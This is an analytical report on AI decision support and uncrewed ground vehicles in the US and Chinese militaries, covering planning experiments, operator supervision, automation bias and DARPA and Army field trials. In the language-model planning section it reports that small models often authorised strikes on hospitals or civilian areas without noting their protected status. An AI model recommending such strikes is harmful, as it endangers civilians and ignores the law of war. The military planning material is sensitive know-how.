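The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true if the people also made mistakes. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds checking each solution would need 50 minutes for each problem, three times as long as the human staff took to write their own plans.

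*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account by Henley, reports that in the third experiment, in autumn 2025, the AI tools generated options in under a minute and 97% of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

The comparison is between the best tool from seven teams, at 97%, and the average for people, at 48%. The people were also working outside their normal training, which Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense was deliberate. Staff who mostly knew air operations had an hour for problems that included electronic signals and a drifting warship, with unfamiliar data and about 20 pages of background to absorb. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human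 planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also reports that the company behind the best tool had carefully adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. The Air Force, which sponsors the programme, did the judging.

Another reason for caution is that the 97% figure may not cover mistakes involving weather, which had caused trouble a few months earlier. Claude's example of a subtle error in the second experiment involved weather, and the simulation in the third still did not fully include it, so staff announced airfield closures and delays manually.

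Even so, the speed advantage is probably real, because it is so large and consistent, and tools that can process 20 pages without losing any of the content would be useful to a tired staff. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

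In May 2026 the Air Force combined several steps. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that separate programs identified possible objects in the incoming data, matched them with available forces and generated options. One air battle manager said his team could now do five or six taskings in the time that one used to take. This is closer to the chain the Army wanted in 1997, but it ran in a simulation and officers made the decisions. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* calls the tools "directly translatable" to the Army, Navy and Marines. That may be true of the software connections, but it is less likely to be true of the plans, because fuel and distance predict an aircraft's arrival much better than a ground robot's.

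### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China said their system, built on DeepSeek's language model, could process 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. It is unclear what the system did with them, because reports differ. The Reuters text in CTech says it can "assess" the scenarios, each with different terrain and forces, while GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025) says it automatically generates them for use in combat simulations. Assessing a scenario is much harder than generating one, because it requires working out who would win or what to do, not just setting out the terrain and forces.

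The scenarios are probably small variations on a few templates. The claimed rate is about 208 scenarios a second. According to Reuters, the researchers said planners would need 48 hours for the same task, which works out to one scenario every 17 seconds without a break, and nobody analyses a battle that quickly. Software that produces such variations quickly could still be valuable for testing plans. But neither account gives any measure of quality, and Reuters could not confirm the claim.

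A later Chinese claim concerns a lower level of command. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) cites a paper in a Chinese journal and reports that the Chinese army has introduced a decision-support program for battalion commanders. The 43% advantage it reports is in decision speed, so it doesn't show that the program outperforms human commanders in other ways.

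### Language models as tactical planners

Planning is hard to test because military decisions rarely have "a single correct answer", as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) puts it. Li and colleagues therefore wrote checklists to score plans. They gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and scored each plan from 0 to 1 on its choice of targets, use of resources, timing and preservation of its own forces.

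| Model | Open ground or desert | Urban | Forces roughly equal | One side over three times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Phi-3 Mini (small) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

All nine models did worse in towns than on open ground, and worse in lopsided fights than in even ones. When the odds were very uneven, the models often recommended retreating too early or making attacks that could not succeed. Their performance also fell sharply when between 20% and 80% of the sentences in each scenario were deleted to simulate missing reports. The small models frequently authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

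Experts in military law wrote the checklists behind these scores, but three of the tested models acted as judges, and those three came first, second and fourth. This doesn't prove bias, since strong models are a natural choice for judges. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also found very little self-preference when they tested for it. Still, a score of 0.94 doesn't necessarily mean that an experienced officer would approve 94% of the plan.

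### Headquarters software and onboard software

| System or test | Where it ran | Whom it was meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT | A computer game, then an Army test platform | Commanders and planning staffs |
| DASH tools | Air Force simulations | Battle managers |
| Xi'an system | University simulation software | Military planners |
| Mission analysis, in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Mainly the model companies' servers | Headquarters staff |
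| Small models, in Li and colleagues | A gaming laptop | Units with no connection to a large computer |

Nearly all of this software advises people at a headquarters, so these experiments don't show that a robot at the front can choose its own plan. A robot that relied on a distant server would need a connection to it, and the company running the server could withhold the service. In the mission analysis test, Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief on one crisis and four out of five on another.

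Only the laptop is a fair stand-in for an onboard computer, because its graphics processor drew about 150 watts, which a car-sized robot could supply. Three small models running on it took 27 to 31 seconds per decision. Compressing them to a quarter of their normal numerical precision cut that time by about a third, but they still met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios. Compression also made the plans worse, with Phi-3 Mini's score falling from 0.22 to 0.12.

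People who expect onboard planning soon can argue, with some evidence, that these results will quickly become outdated. Two of the three small models date from 2024, and the method in FastRoverVLA lets a driving model replan far less often. GLM-5.3, the best large model that anyone can download, scored 0.505 on mission analysis against 0.574 for the best overall, but with only ten scenarios, that gap may be due to chance. An army could run such a model on its own server at a brigade headquarters without involving an outside company. The robot would still have to plan for itself over the last few kilometres, and Qwen3.5-4B, the newest of the small models, did no better than Phi-3 Mini.

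A better argument for the optimists is that a robot seldom needs a full staff plan. Young and Kott describe a "playbook" method, in which a person picks a prepared plan, adjusts a few details and tells a team of robots to carry it out. They imagined three to five small robots guarding a cleared building so that the platoon could move on. A cargo robot has even fewer options (continue, hide, wait or turn back), and a small computer can compare them quickly. The Jackal robot in the EnCoMP trials already used cover without a person steering it. But choosing between hiding and hurrying on is hard because it depends on what the enemy has seen and intends to do. The evidence for software is weakest on judging this.

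### Simulated success and a real enemy

Picking the plan with the highest simulated score tends to overstate that plan's chance of success. Suppose software generates 300 plans for a problem, as the DASH tools did, and each has a 50% chance of success. If a simulator runs each plan 20 times, there is an 83% chance that at least one plan will win 16 or more of its runs by luck. The software would then rank that plan first, with a success rate of 80% or better. Generating more plans makes the exaggeration worse. Running the top plan through a new set of simulations would expose the exaggeration.

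Running a simulation many times doesn't correct wrong assumptions about the enemy. If the programmers assumed that enemy drones stay on the ground in rain, the software will favour attacks in the rain, and a better search method will make it do so more consistently. A panel of officers may notice such an assumption. But officers who rate a plan on paper are judging how sensible it is before anyone has opposed it, so a plan they rate highly can still fail.

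A real enemy also learns. A robot may get through the first time it approaches along a drainage ditch, but by the third time the enemy may have mined it, and the plan's old score would no longer apply. Testing for this would require human opponents who know how the software plans, want to beat it and get several attempts. The Air Force seems to be moving in that direction. A later sprint in the series included ambiguous problems and rules of engagement that changed during the run, and Ohlund said the work had focused on game theory, the mathematics of choosing against an opponent who is also choosing. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes faster decisions and better teamwork, but gives no figure for how many plans were viable.

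## Studies of people supervising robots

The US Air Force expects people to check the plans its software writes. Formal authority doesn't guarantee that someone can exercise judgement, because they also need to know what is happening and have time to act. This gets harder as one person supervises more robots.

### How many robots can one person run?

Researchers estimate this number with a formula they call fan-out:

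fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time.

Neglect time is how long a robot can keep working usefully without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then has to spend on it. If a robot can drive for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the formula gives 1 + 4/1 = 5 robots, because the person can spend one minute on each of five robots in every five-minute cycle. On harder terrain, the same robot might manage only 2 minutes and then need 2 minutes of help, which gives 1 + 2/2 = 2 robots. A unit that assigns each person five robots based on road driving could therefore overload them in a wood.

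Fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, depends heavily on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises early work by Olsen and Wood in which people assigned goals to simulated robots searching an area. The benefit of adding robots tailed off after about eight. A search-and-rescue experiment in *Plan or not* (2014) produced a fan-out of 1.66, or 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself. A single robot therefore took up about 60% of a person's time without planning ability and 43% with it.

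The Texas robot in the terrain experiments averaged 876 metres between interventions on the shared routes, which would take at least seven minutes even at its top speed. If each intervention took a minute, then by the formula one person could supervise eight such robots. But the seven minutes were not really neglect time, because somebody was watching the robot in those trials and could see when it needed help. A person supervising eight robots could not watch them all that closely.

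### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator supervising ten laboratory robots would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

Suppose that the 4 minutes and the 1 minute in the five-robot example are only averages and that calls for help come at random. A standard queueing calculation shows that at least one robot would be waiting for attention about 55% of the time, with an average wait of about 75 seconds. With three robots, the figures fall to 21% and 28 seconds. At the front, a robot may be standing in the open while it waits. The calls are also unlikely to be independent, since jamming can stop every robot in the area at once.

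The person also has to regain awareness, which means working out where the robot is, what it was trying to do and why it stopped. If that takes 30 seconds on top of the minute of help, fan-out drops from 5 to about 3.7, so the person can run three robots. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising inspection drones, allowed 5 seconds for regaining awareness before 33 seconds of manual control. Five seconds may be enough for a drone in clear air, but the person may need longer for a robot stuck in a wood, where the camera may show little except mud and branches.

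A second operator might help. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) examined how operators lose track of what their robots are doing, in an experiment with 28 participants and eight real robots. It concluded that giving each operator a separate speciality may not be best, because overlapping responsibilities offer flexibility. An operator who already knows part of what a robot was doing should also be able to take over sooner.

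The formula also leaves out stress. In *From One to Many* (2024), people felt more mental load and emotional arousal when they had more active robots to deal with. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the number changes. In an online study, 34 members of the public watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, one of which vanished partway through. They then named its colour and rated their workload. They tended to rate the workload at least as high when the previous clip had slightly more drones as when it had the same number. Several said that a reduction was a relief, so the earlier strain seems to have eased without disappearing at once. Participants named the right colour less often after an increase of eight or more drones. The task was far simpler than running a mission, but the result is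 a reason for caution about giving a busy supervisor another unit's robots.

### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested much larger groups of robots, sending swarms of small drones and ground robots through mock towns at US Army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

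The commander wore a virtual reality headset and rarely steered any of the vehicles. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a prepared play and adjusts it to the conditions. One play might send several vehicles to look at a building. Software could choose which vehicles to send, and each vehicle planned its own path.

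At the final exercise, in November 2021, two commanders mostly took turns commanding. Neither took part as a soldier, and both had worked on the system for four years and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Sensors recorded signals such as heart rate, breathing and speech, and a program used them to calculate a workload score every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%, though the paper gives 3.2%) reached the overload threshold. The longest overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. It happened while the communications network was failing and the commander was trying to issue orders.

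Overload was much more common at busy moments. In the first 35 minutes of a demonstration for visitors, it accounted for 16% of the scores. The highest score that day came when the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked and whether returning ones had finished their tasks or been disabled. Later, the same commander was overloaded for 3 minutes 35 seconds while assessing how many vehicles were still active. Regaining awareness of the vehicles' status therefore seems to have been one of the hardest parts of the job.

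The ratio of one person to 100 robots includes simulated vehicles and counts only the person at the controls. On the main days of data collection, the commander had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, and simulated ones took the total past 100. Most of the real vehicles were aircraft. On the visitors' day, for example, there were 81 aircraft and 10 ground robots. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and sometimes told the commander which plays to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team split the work into five roles. That team's commander set objectives and changed the plan, while a separate operator gave the swarm its orders. Hinton warns that managing ground robots may take more soldiers overall.

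The scores also measured the commanders' workload, not the quality of their decisions. The job was largely visual, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model. Printed tags represented enemies, civilians and explosives, so the commanders did not have to judge whether a person was hostile. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could increase the workload.

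One commander recalled periods when data from the vehicles arrived at least half a minute late. The team kept issuing orders even though it knew the positions on the display were wrong. "We were flying blind," the commander said. The commander was still on the loop by the usual definition, but had no reliable way of knowing when to intervene.

### Evidence from soldiers

Few experiments seem to have studied soldiers directing several ground robots. The closest recent study is *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), which tested an interface for giving commands to a self-driving vehicle instead of steering it. Its 14 participants had experience operating ground vehicles remotely, some of them from the army, including one who had commanded an uncrewed border-patrol vehicle in the infantry. The researchers ran the study over Zoom. Such a test can show whether experienced operators find the commands usable,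 but not how well they would choose between them under fire.

There is even less evidence on supervising robots that are given goals in plain language. The Army has not reported how well the soldiers at Fort Irwin supervised COA-GPT, which accepts missions written as text. Ordinary language makes orders quicker to give, but it can hide gaps in them. For example, "Take the water to the platoon by the barn" doesn't specify which barn, or whether to wait if a drone appears, which a human driver would probably ask about.

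### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Even a supervisor watching only one robot may accept bad advice from it. Researchers call relying too much on machine advice "automation bias" and rejecting good machine advice "algorithm aversion".

People can die when operators trust an automated system too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of American Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

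Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults from the general public, not soldiers, in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

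People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. This peaked at 25% for those with a little more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include people who switched to the right answer. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, so taking advice was often reasonable.

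In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who had military training but were not yet officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, bad advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages are low partly because they include trials with good advice. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

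This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it doesn't prove that their training caused the difference, because the public took the survey three years earlier, before AI chatbots were common.

The figures for ignoring good advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so if those figures are taken literally, both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The study probably counted advice as followed only when someone changed their answer, so people whose first answer was already right seem to have been counted as rejecting the advice. The true rate of algorithm aversion is probably much lower.

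Supervising a robot may also encourage automation bias more than these experiments did. Participants had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas a robot's software may draw a box round a "target" before its operator has looked at the picture. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Someone supervising several robots is especially prone to these errors, because they rely largely on alarms to know where to look.

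More accurate software won't necessarily reduce automation bias. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. An interface could prompt operators to make their own identification before showing the system's, but that would take time they may not have.

### Three arrangements of control

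A person in charge of an army's robot can approve each of its actions, set a mission and watch, or set limits in advance and let the robot act within them.

| | Approving each act | Setting a mission and watching | Setting limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person knows | What the robot's sensors and software show at that moment | The plan and a summary of its progress | What maps and intelligence showed beforehand |
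| How long they have | Often seconds; longer if the robot can safely wait | Minutes or hours to plan, perhaps seconds to catch a mistake | Hours or days, but none when the event happens |
| What they can still stop if the link fails | New acts, because the robot cannot get approval | Nothing, unless they told the robot beforehand to halt or return | Nothing further, but the limits still apply |

A person who approves each act has the most recent information about that decision. This is also the only one of the three arrangements in which losing the link automatically prevents the next act, though the person can't call back one already under way. Its weakness is the number of decisions the person must make, especially when most alarms are false, as in the earlier detector example. Operators may dismiss a real alarm after several false ones, or stop checking after seeing the software get everything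 right.

Giving a robot a mission and then monitoring it works well for long drives, because the supervisor can ignore details such as puddles and think about the route or whether to turn back. This approach depends on the supervisor noticing trouble in time, which the OFFSET commanders could not do reliably when their data was late.

Limits set in advance work without a communications link, but only if the robot can detect when it has reached them. An order to stop after 40 minutes requires only a clock. An order to stay west of a road requires an accurate position, which jamming may take away. An order not to fire on anyone surrendering requires the robot to recognise surrender, and the person who wrote the order can't help once the link is down.

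In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that people should move from controlling machines towards commanding them. In their view, the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them. They draw on mission command, a military tradition in which a leader states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates work out how to achieve that result. Their argument rests on an imagined scenario, not an experiment, but it has some support from the OFFSET programme, where one commander said that picking vehicles by hand left no attention for "any higher level tasks".

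Critics can cite the same programme. In her interview with Oregon State University, Adams said that starting a mission plan hardly changed a commander's workload, because the commander was just "hitting a button to deploy the vehicles". Pressing the button did not show that the commander had considered what each vehicle would do, though somebody may have thought hard about the plan beforehand. One commander also said there was no real way to amend the plan's structure as new intelligence arrived, although commanders could issue new plays. Mission command works between people partly because a subordinate can recognise that an order no longer makes sense, whereas a robot may keep following it.

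Both arguments can be right because they apply to different decisions. A commander loses very little by no longer choosing which side of a puddle a robot takes, and may make a better decision about turning back. But deciding whether someone is hostile depends on details that a summary leaves out, so freeing the commander's attention helps only if those details are available. They mostly were not available in OFFSET, where the team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact.

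## Field trials by DARPA and the US Army

OFFSET's commanders could leave the steering to software, but most of their vehicles were aircraft. DARPA has tested self-driving ground vehicles on rough country since 2004, when it offered $1 million to the winner of the first Grand Challenge, a driverless race through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished the course of about 230 kilometres, and the best covered less than 12. At the second Grand Challenge, in October 2005, five vehicles completed a desert course of 212 kilometres. The winner, Stanford University's modified Volkswagen, Stanley, took just under seven hours, averaging about 31 kilometres per hour. DARPA had chosen the route, much of it on dirt roads, and gave the teams a file of closely spaced satellite coordinates shortly before the start. Stanley's software therefore made only the third and fourth decisions in a supply run: where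 to go in the next few metres and how to respond to an obstacle.

### RACER's speeds and distances

In RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), which began in 2021 and was winding up by January 2026, DARPA moved testing off the roads. The minimum goal, according to the agency's programme description, *RACER*, was software that could drive across country as fast as a person. DARPA gave every team the same two-ton wheeled vehicle with the same sensors and computers, so that differences in performance would come from the software.

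The third experiment, at Fort Irwin in the Mojave in March 2023, was the first with nobody aboard, though a safety operator followed in another vehicle. HSToday reported that teams from Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Washington completed more than 55 runs and reached about 25 miles per hour (40 kilometres per hour). They covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour).

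RACER's average of 16 kilometres per hour is about half the average Stanley reached 18 years earlier. The comparison is unfair to RACER, because Stanley had a marked route and the RACER vehicles had to get past rocks, bushes and ditches that could disable them. RACER's average is also well above the 10 kilometres per hour that Hinton cites for a military vehicle on unstructured ground. Still, a buyer should expect journeys to take more than twice as long as the figure of "25 miles per hour" suggests. The runs were also fairly short. HSToday gives a range of roughly four to 11 miles, but the totals work out at less than 4.5 miles (7.2 kilometres) per run.

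The fourth experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was a better test of whether the software could handle unfamiliar terrain. The two remaining teams had never driven in the area, had seen no sensor data from it, and had no practice before the official runs. They could improve their software only on site during the experiment. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), the teams completed more than 30 runs, covered over 150 miles (240 kilometres) and reached 30 miles per hour on terrain with trees, creek crossings and ditches hidden by plants. Night runs went about as well as daytime ones.

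In Texas, DARPA also tested a 12-ton tracked vehicle similar in size to the robots the Army wanted for combat. It drove more than 30 miles by following a route. This tested whether the software could control a much heavier machine, but provided less evidence that it could choose its own way. During the same experiment, DARPA began work on planning software that would take account of tactics, and asked soldiers at the base what the software should consider. DARPA's closing announcement, *RACER’s finish line* (2026), does not mention how that work turned out.

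The most useful figure DARPA left out is the number of interventions, which it did not publish for either experiment or in the closing announcement. It was clearly counting them, since its goals for the second phase were higher speeds "at lower intervention rates". Without the counts, the distances are hard to interpret. At one intervention every 10 kilometres, 150 miles of driving would need about 24 interventions. At one every 876 metres, the rate of the Texas A&M robot on its shared routes, it would need about 275. A crew could plan a supply run at the first rate, but at the second they would have to watch the robot almost constantly.

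### Predicting ground the sensors cannot see

DARPA calls the way its software perceives terrain the programme's most significant accomplishment. The central idea is to predict ground the sensors can't see yet and track how uncertain each prediction is.

Prediction matters because a cautious vehicle has to be able to stop within the ground it has already checked. Its stopping distance is

s = vt + v² / 2a,

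where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is how hard it can brake. Suppose the delay is half a second and the vehicle can slow by 3 metres per second every second on loose soil. If a crest hides everything more than 10 metres ahead, it must keep below about 23 kilometres per hour. To drive at RACER's top speed of 30 miles per hour, it needs about 37 metres of known ground. Better brakes or a taller sensor mast would help a little, but in hilly or overgrown country the view will often be shorter than that.

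Human drivers assume that the road continues where they cannot see it. In DARPA's example, a driver goes over a gentle hill without braking because roads seldom end without warning, but slows down on seeing traffic cones and an awkwardly parked car. RACER's software is meant to do the same by combining sensor data with what similar ground has usually turned out to be like. The vehicle drives more cautiously when the prediction is uncertain. Triest and colleagues' TravSUITE works on the same principle.

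This is a sensible way to gain speed, but its reliability depends on how well the training data matches the ground ahead. In a war, a road can end at a crater or a blown bridge, and training on American ranges will have included few of either. The uncertainty measure would help if something visible looked odd, as the cones do in DARPA's example, but it might not register a fresh crater hidden just behind a crest. DARPA hasn't published how often the predictions were wrong, or how often the software reported low uncertainty when the vehicle should have slowed down.

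Quick retraining could reduce the problem. Stuart Young, who managed RACER, said that adapting the software to a new environment used to take weeks and now takes a day. That would be a large gain for an army that moves to a different region or whose ground turns to mud in the autumn rain. But retraining probably still requires recordings of the new terrain, which someone would have to collect first. DARPA has not released a comparison of the same vehicle on the same ground before and after retraining, which would show how much the robot learns.

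### Clearing mines and scouting

In October 2025 the Army's 36th Engineer Brigade used the 12-ton vehicle in a live-fire exercise at Fort Hood, Texas. It carried a line charge, a string of explosives that a rocket pulls across a minefield so that the blast opens a lane. Soldiers normally have to bring the charge close to the minefield themselves, so this is an obvious job for an uncrewed vehicle.

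Sources further from the unit gave the robot a larger role. Davis (2025), in *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*, writing for the Army corps that took part, called the vehicle "semi-autonomous" and said it carried the charge over rugged terrain to its firing point. DARPA said the demonstration showed how an autonomous vehicle can clear a passage through a minefield. *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, said the purpose was to "autonomously clear a lane through a minefield". Davis's account is the safest to rely on, because getting to the firing point is the only part of the job that any source describes the software as doing.

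A month later, soldiers from the reconnaissance squadron of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment sent the smaller wheeled vehicles on long-range scouting missions at Fort Irwin. The regiment was playing the enemy in a live exercise against other troops, who had good reason to look for its scouts. That makes it the most realistic of the RACER trials and the only one with human opponents.

| Decision | Mine clearing, October 2025 | Scouting, November 2025 |
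|---|---|---|
| The goal | Army engineers | Cavalry soldiers |
| The route | Not published | Not published |
| The next few metres | Software | Software |
| Response to an enemy | No opposing force | Not published |
| Use of force | Not published who fired the charge | The vehicles carried surveillance sensors |
| Turning back | Not published | Not published |

DARPA's heading for the scouting exercise was "No Babysitter Needed", and the agency said the autumn tests had shown that RACER vehicles could cross complex terrain without human intervention. That would be true even if they had done so on only one run. Young said robots could replace the dangerous trips in which human scouts go "12 or 15 km into enemy territory", but he gave no distance for the robots themselves. Sergeant First Class Gavin Ros, who used the vehicles, said RACER was "working very well for what we need it to". His approval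 is some evidence that the vehicles are useful, but a scout that drives well and misses the enemy has failed, and DARPA released no figures for how many enemy positions the vehicles correctly reported, or how many vehicles the other side found or knocked out.

The exercise also provides little evidence of how the software handles unfamiliar terrain. RACER had held its first and third experiments at Fort Irwin, and its eighth and last took place there too, so the software had probably gained as much experience there as almost anywhere.

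### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

While DARPA worked on software, the Army was trying to buy a robot it could send into battle ahead of its crewed vehicles. It had already given up on one self-driving system, the Autonomous Navigation System, a package of sensors, processors and software that began under Future Combat Systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Army later planned to use the system on a robot for countering roadside bombs, then cancelled both in 2011.

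The next attempt was the Robotic Combat Vehicle. An Army plan from January 2019, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), called for three versions, from an expendable one of no more than 10 tons to one of up to 30 tons meant to defeat any enemy armoured vehicle. They were to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks, and operators would control them from other vehicles. The Army hoped that AI would eventually let one person control several.

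GAO reviewed the effort in August 2020 and described it as a set of experiments to find out whether the technology was mature enough to buy. Testing before buying was reasonable, since GAO estimated that earlier failed attempts to replace some of the Army's ageing combat vehicles had cost roughly $23 billion.

One of those experiments was ending at Fort Carson, Colorado, when the review came out. Soldiers spent five weeks with four old M113 troop carriers converted to run without crews, though people still decided whether to fire. Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles* (2020) quotes Major Corey Wallace describing the self-driving as "very limited waypoint navigation", in which a person picked points on a map and the robot found its way between them. It could get round rocks, stumps and fallen logs but could not handle ditches or puddles. The target-detection software worked well when the vehicle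 was still, but when it moved, the sights bounced too much for the software to get a clear picture.

The soldiers often had simpler complaints. Sergeant Matthew Morris, who drove one of the robots, couldn't hear anything because it had no microphone. Operators also couldn't feel the vehicle tilting or its tracks sinking into sand, so Wallace suggested giving them an artificial horizon like the one in an aircraft cockpit. But the soldiers said they needed only about 30 minutes to learn the controls, which surprised the general in charge. Each robot took two operators, and the Army was considering adding a sergeant to oversee each pair of robots. It aimed to have one person controlling 12 robots by 2035.

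The ratio of people to robots had not improved by 2024, when soldiers tried newer prototypes at Fort Irwin. Five people, a driver and two crews of two, rode in one vehicle behind two robots. They also had to stay close to the robots. Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* (2024) reports that the radio link worked at 1,000 to 2,000 metres in the open and as little as 500 metres among trees or buildings. The limit in open ground at Fort Carson had been 2,000 metres, and the general there had expected a new radio to extend it by 2022.

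This undermined the main reason for having the robot, because an enemy with anti-tank missiles could hit the vehicle behind, with five soldiers in it, as easily as the empty ones in front. Satellite links would solve the range problem, but they add delay, and Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, was concerned about anything over about 250 milliseconds. A robot travelling at 20 miles per hour covers more than two metres in that time, so an operator would correct its steering too late and might then overcorrect. Dean thought the first robots might lay smoke instead, which is useful but a much smaller role than leading an attack.

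Better self-driving would have reduced the demands on the radio. The Army had been developing its own software for more than 12 years, and in spring 2024 it used that software to drive trucks on highways in Saudi Arabia, at reduced speed, with escort vehicles and a safety operator behind every wheel. According to Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach* (2024), the trucks mistook speed bumps and bridges for obstacles, then stopped or handed control back to the operator. Those mistakes are safe on a highway with a person in the cab, but the Army intended the same family of software for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which would drive off-road with nobody aboard.

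Commercial software was not ready either. After an assessment of off-road software in June 2024, Dean said industry was "nowhere near where people think" (Defense News, 2024). In November he said the technology was "not that great" and still led to "a lot of interventions where the soldier has to step in" (Minadeo, 2024, *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts*).

Dean was speaking a year after RACER's 150 miles in Texas, and his account may differ from DARPA's because the two measure different things. DARPA announced distance and top speed, with the software's developers on site, while Dean was asking how often a soldier would have to take over. He gave no figure, but as an official with a programme to defend, he had little to gain by making its technology sound worse than it was. His remark suggests that interventions were frequent enough in 2024 to matter in the field.

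The Army chose Textron to build the Robotic Combat Vehicle in March 2025 and stopped the programme two months later. The reasons it gave were mostly about money rather than autonomy. One official objected to choosing a single company and paying "almost $3 million per copy". Luber and Navas report that the Army also found the programme too focused on hardware. The Congressional Research Service thought the Army was looking for a cheaper approach, not abandoning the idea. That interpretation gained support by August, when the Army was asking companies for robotic vehicles costing less than $650,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025).

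By July 2026, the jobs the Army wanted robots to do had changed as well. Breaking Defense (2026) listed the Army's three priorities for autonomy that month as breaching obstacles, sustainment (mostly moving supplies) and fires (artillery and similar weapons). The list left out scouting ahead of tanks and guarding their flanks, the original purpose of the Robotic Combat Vehicle. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army was also looking for a self-driving vehicle to recover broken equipment from combat zones, and that it often turned to Ukraine's experience for ideas. The Army hadn't given up on armed robots. During an exercise in Louisiana in April 2026, soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division positioned a wheeled robot with a heavy machine gun to keep watch over an area, but they operated the gun remotely.

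### Robots that carry a squad's load

The Army had an easier time with a much less ambitious machine, the Squad Multipurpose Equipment Transport (S-MET), a small vehicle that carries an infantry squad's kit. The original requirement was to move 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms) for 60 miles in under 72 hours. That is an average of 1.3 kilometres per hour including stops, so the challenge was load and endurance. Luber and Navas report that the Army chose a General Dynamics vehicle in 2018 and received 16 in 2022.

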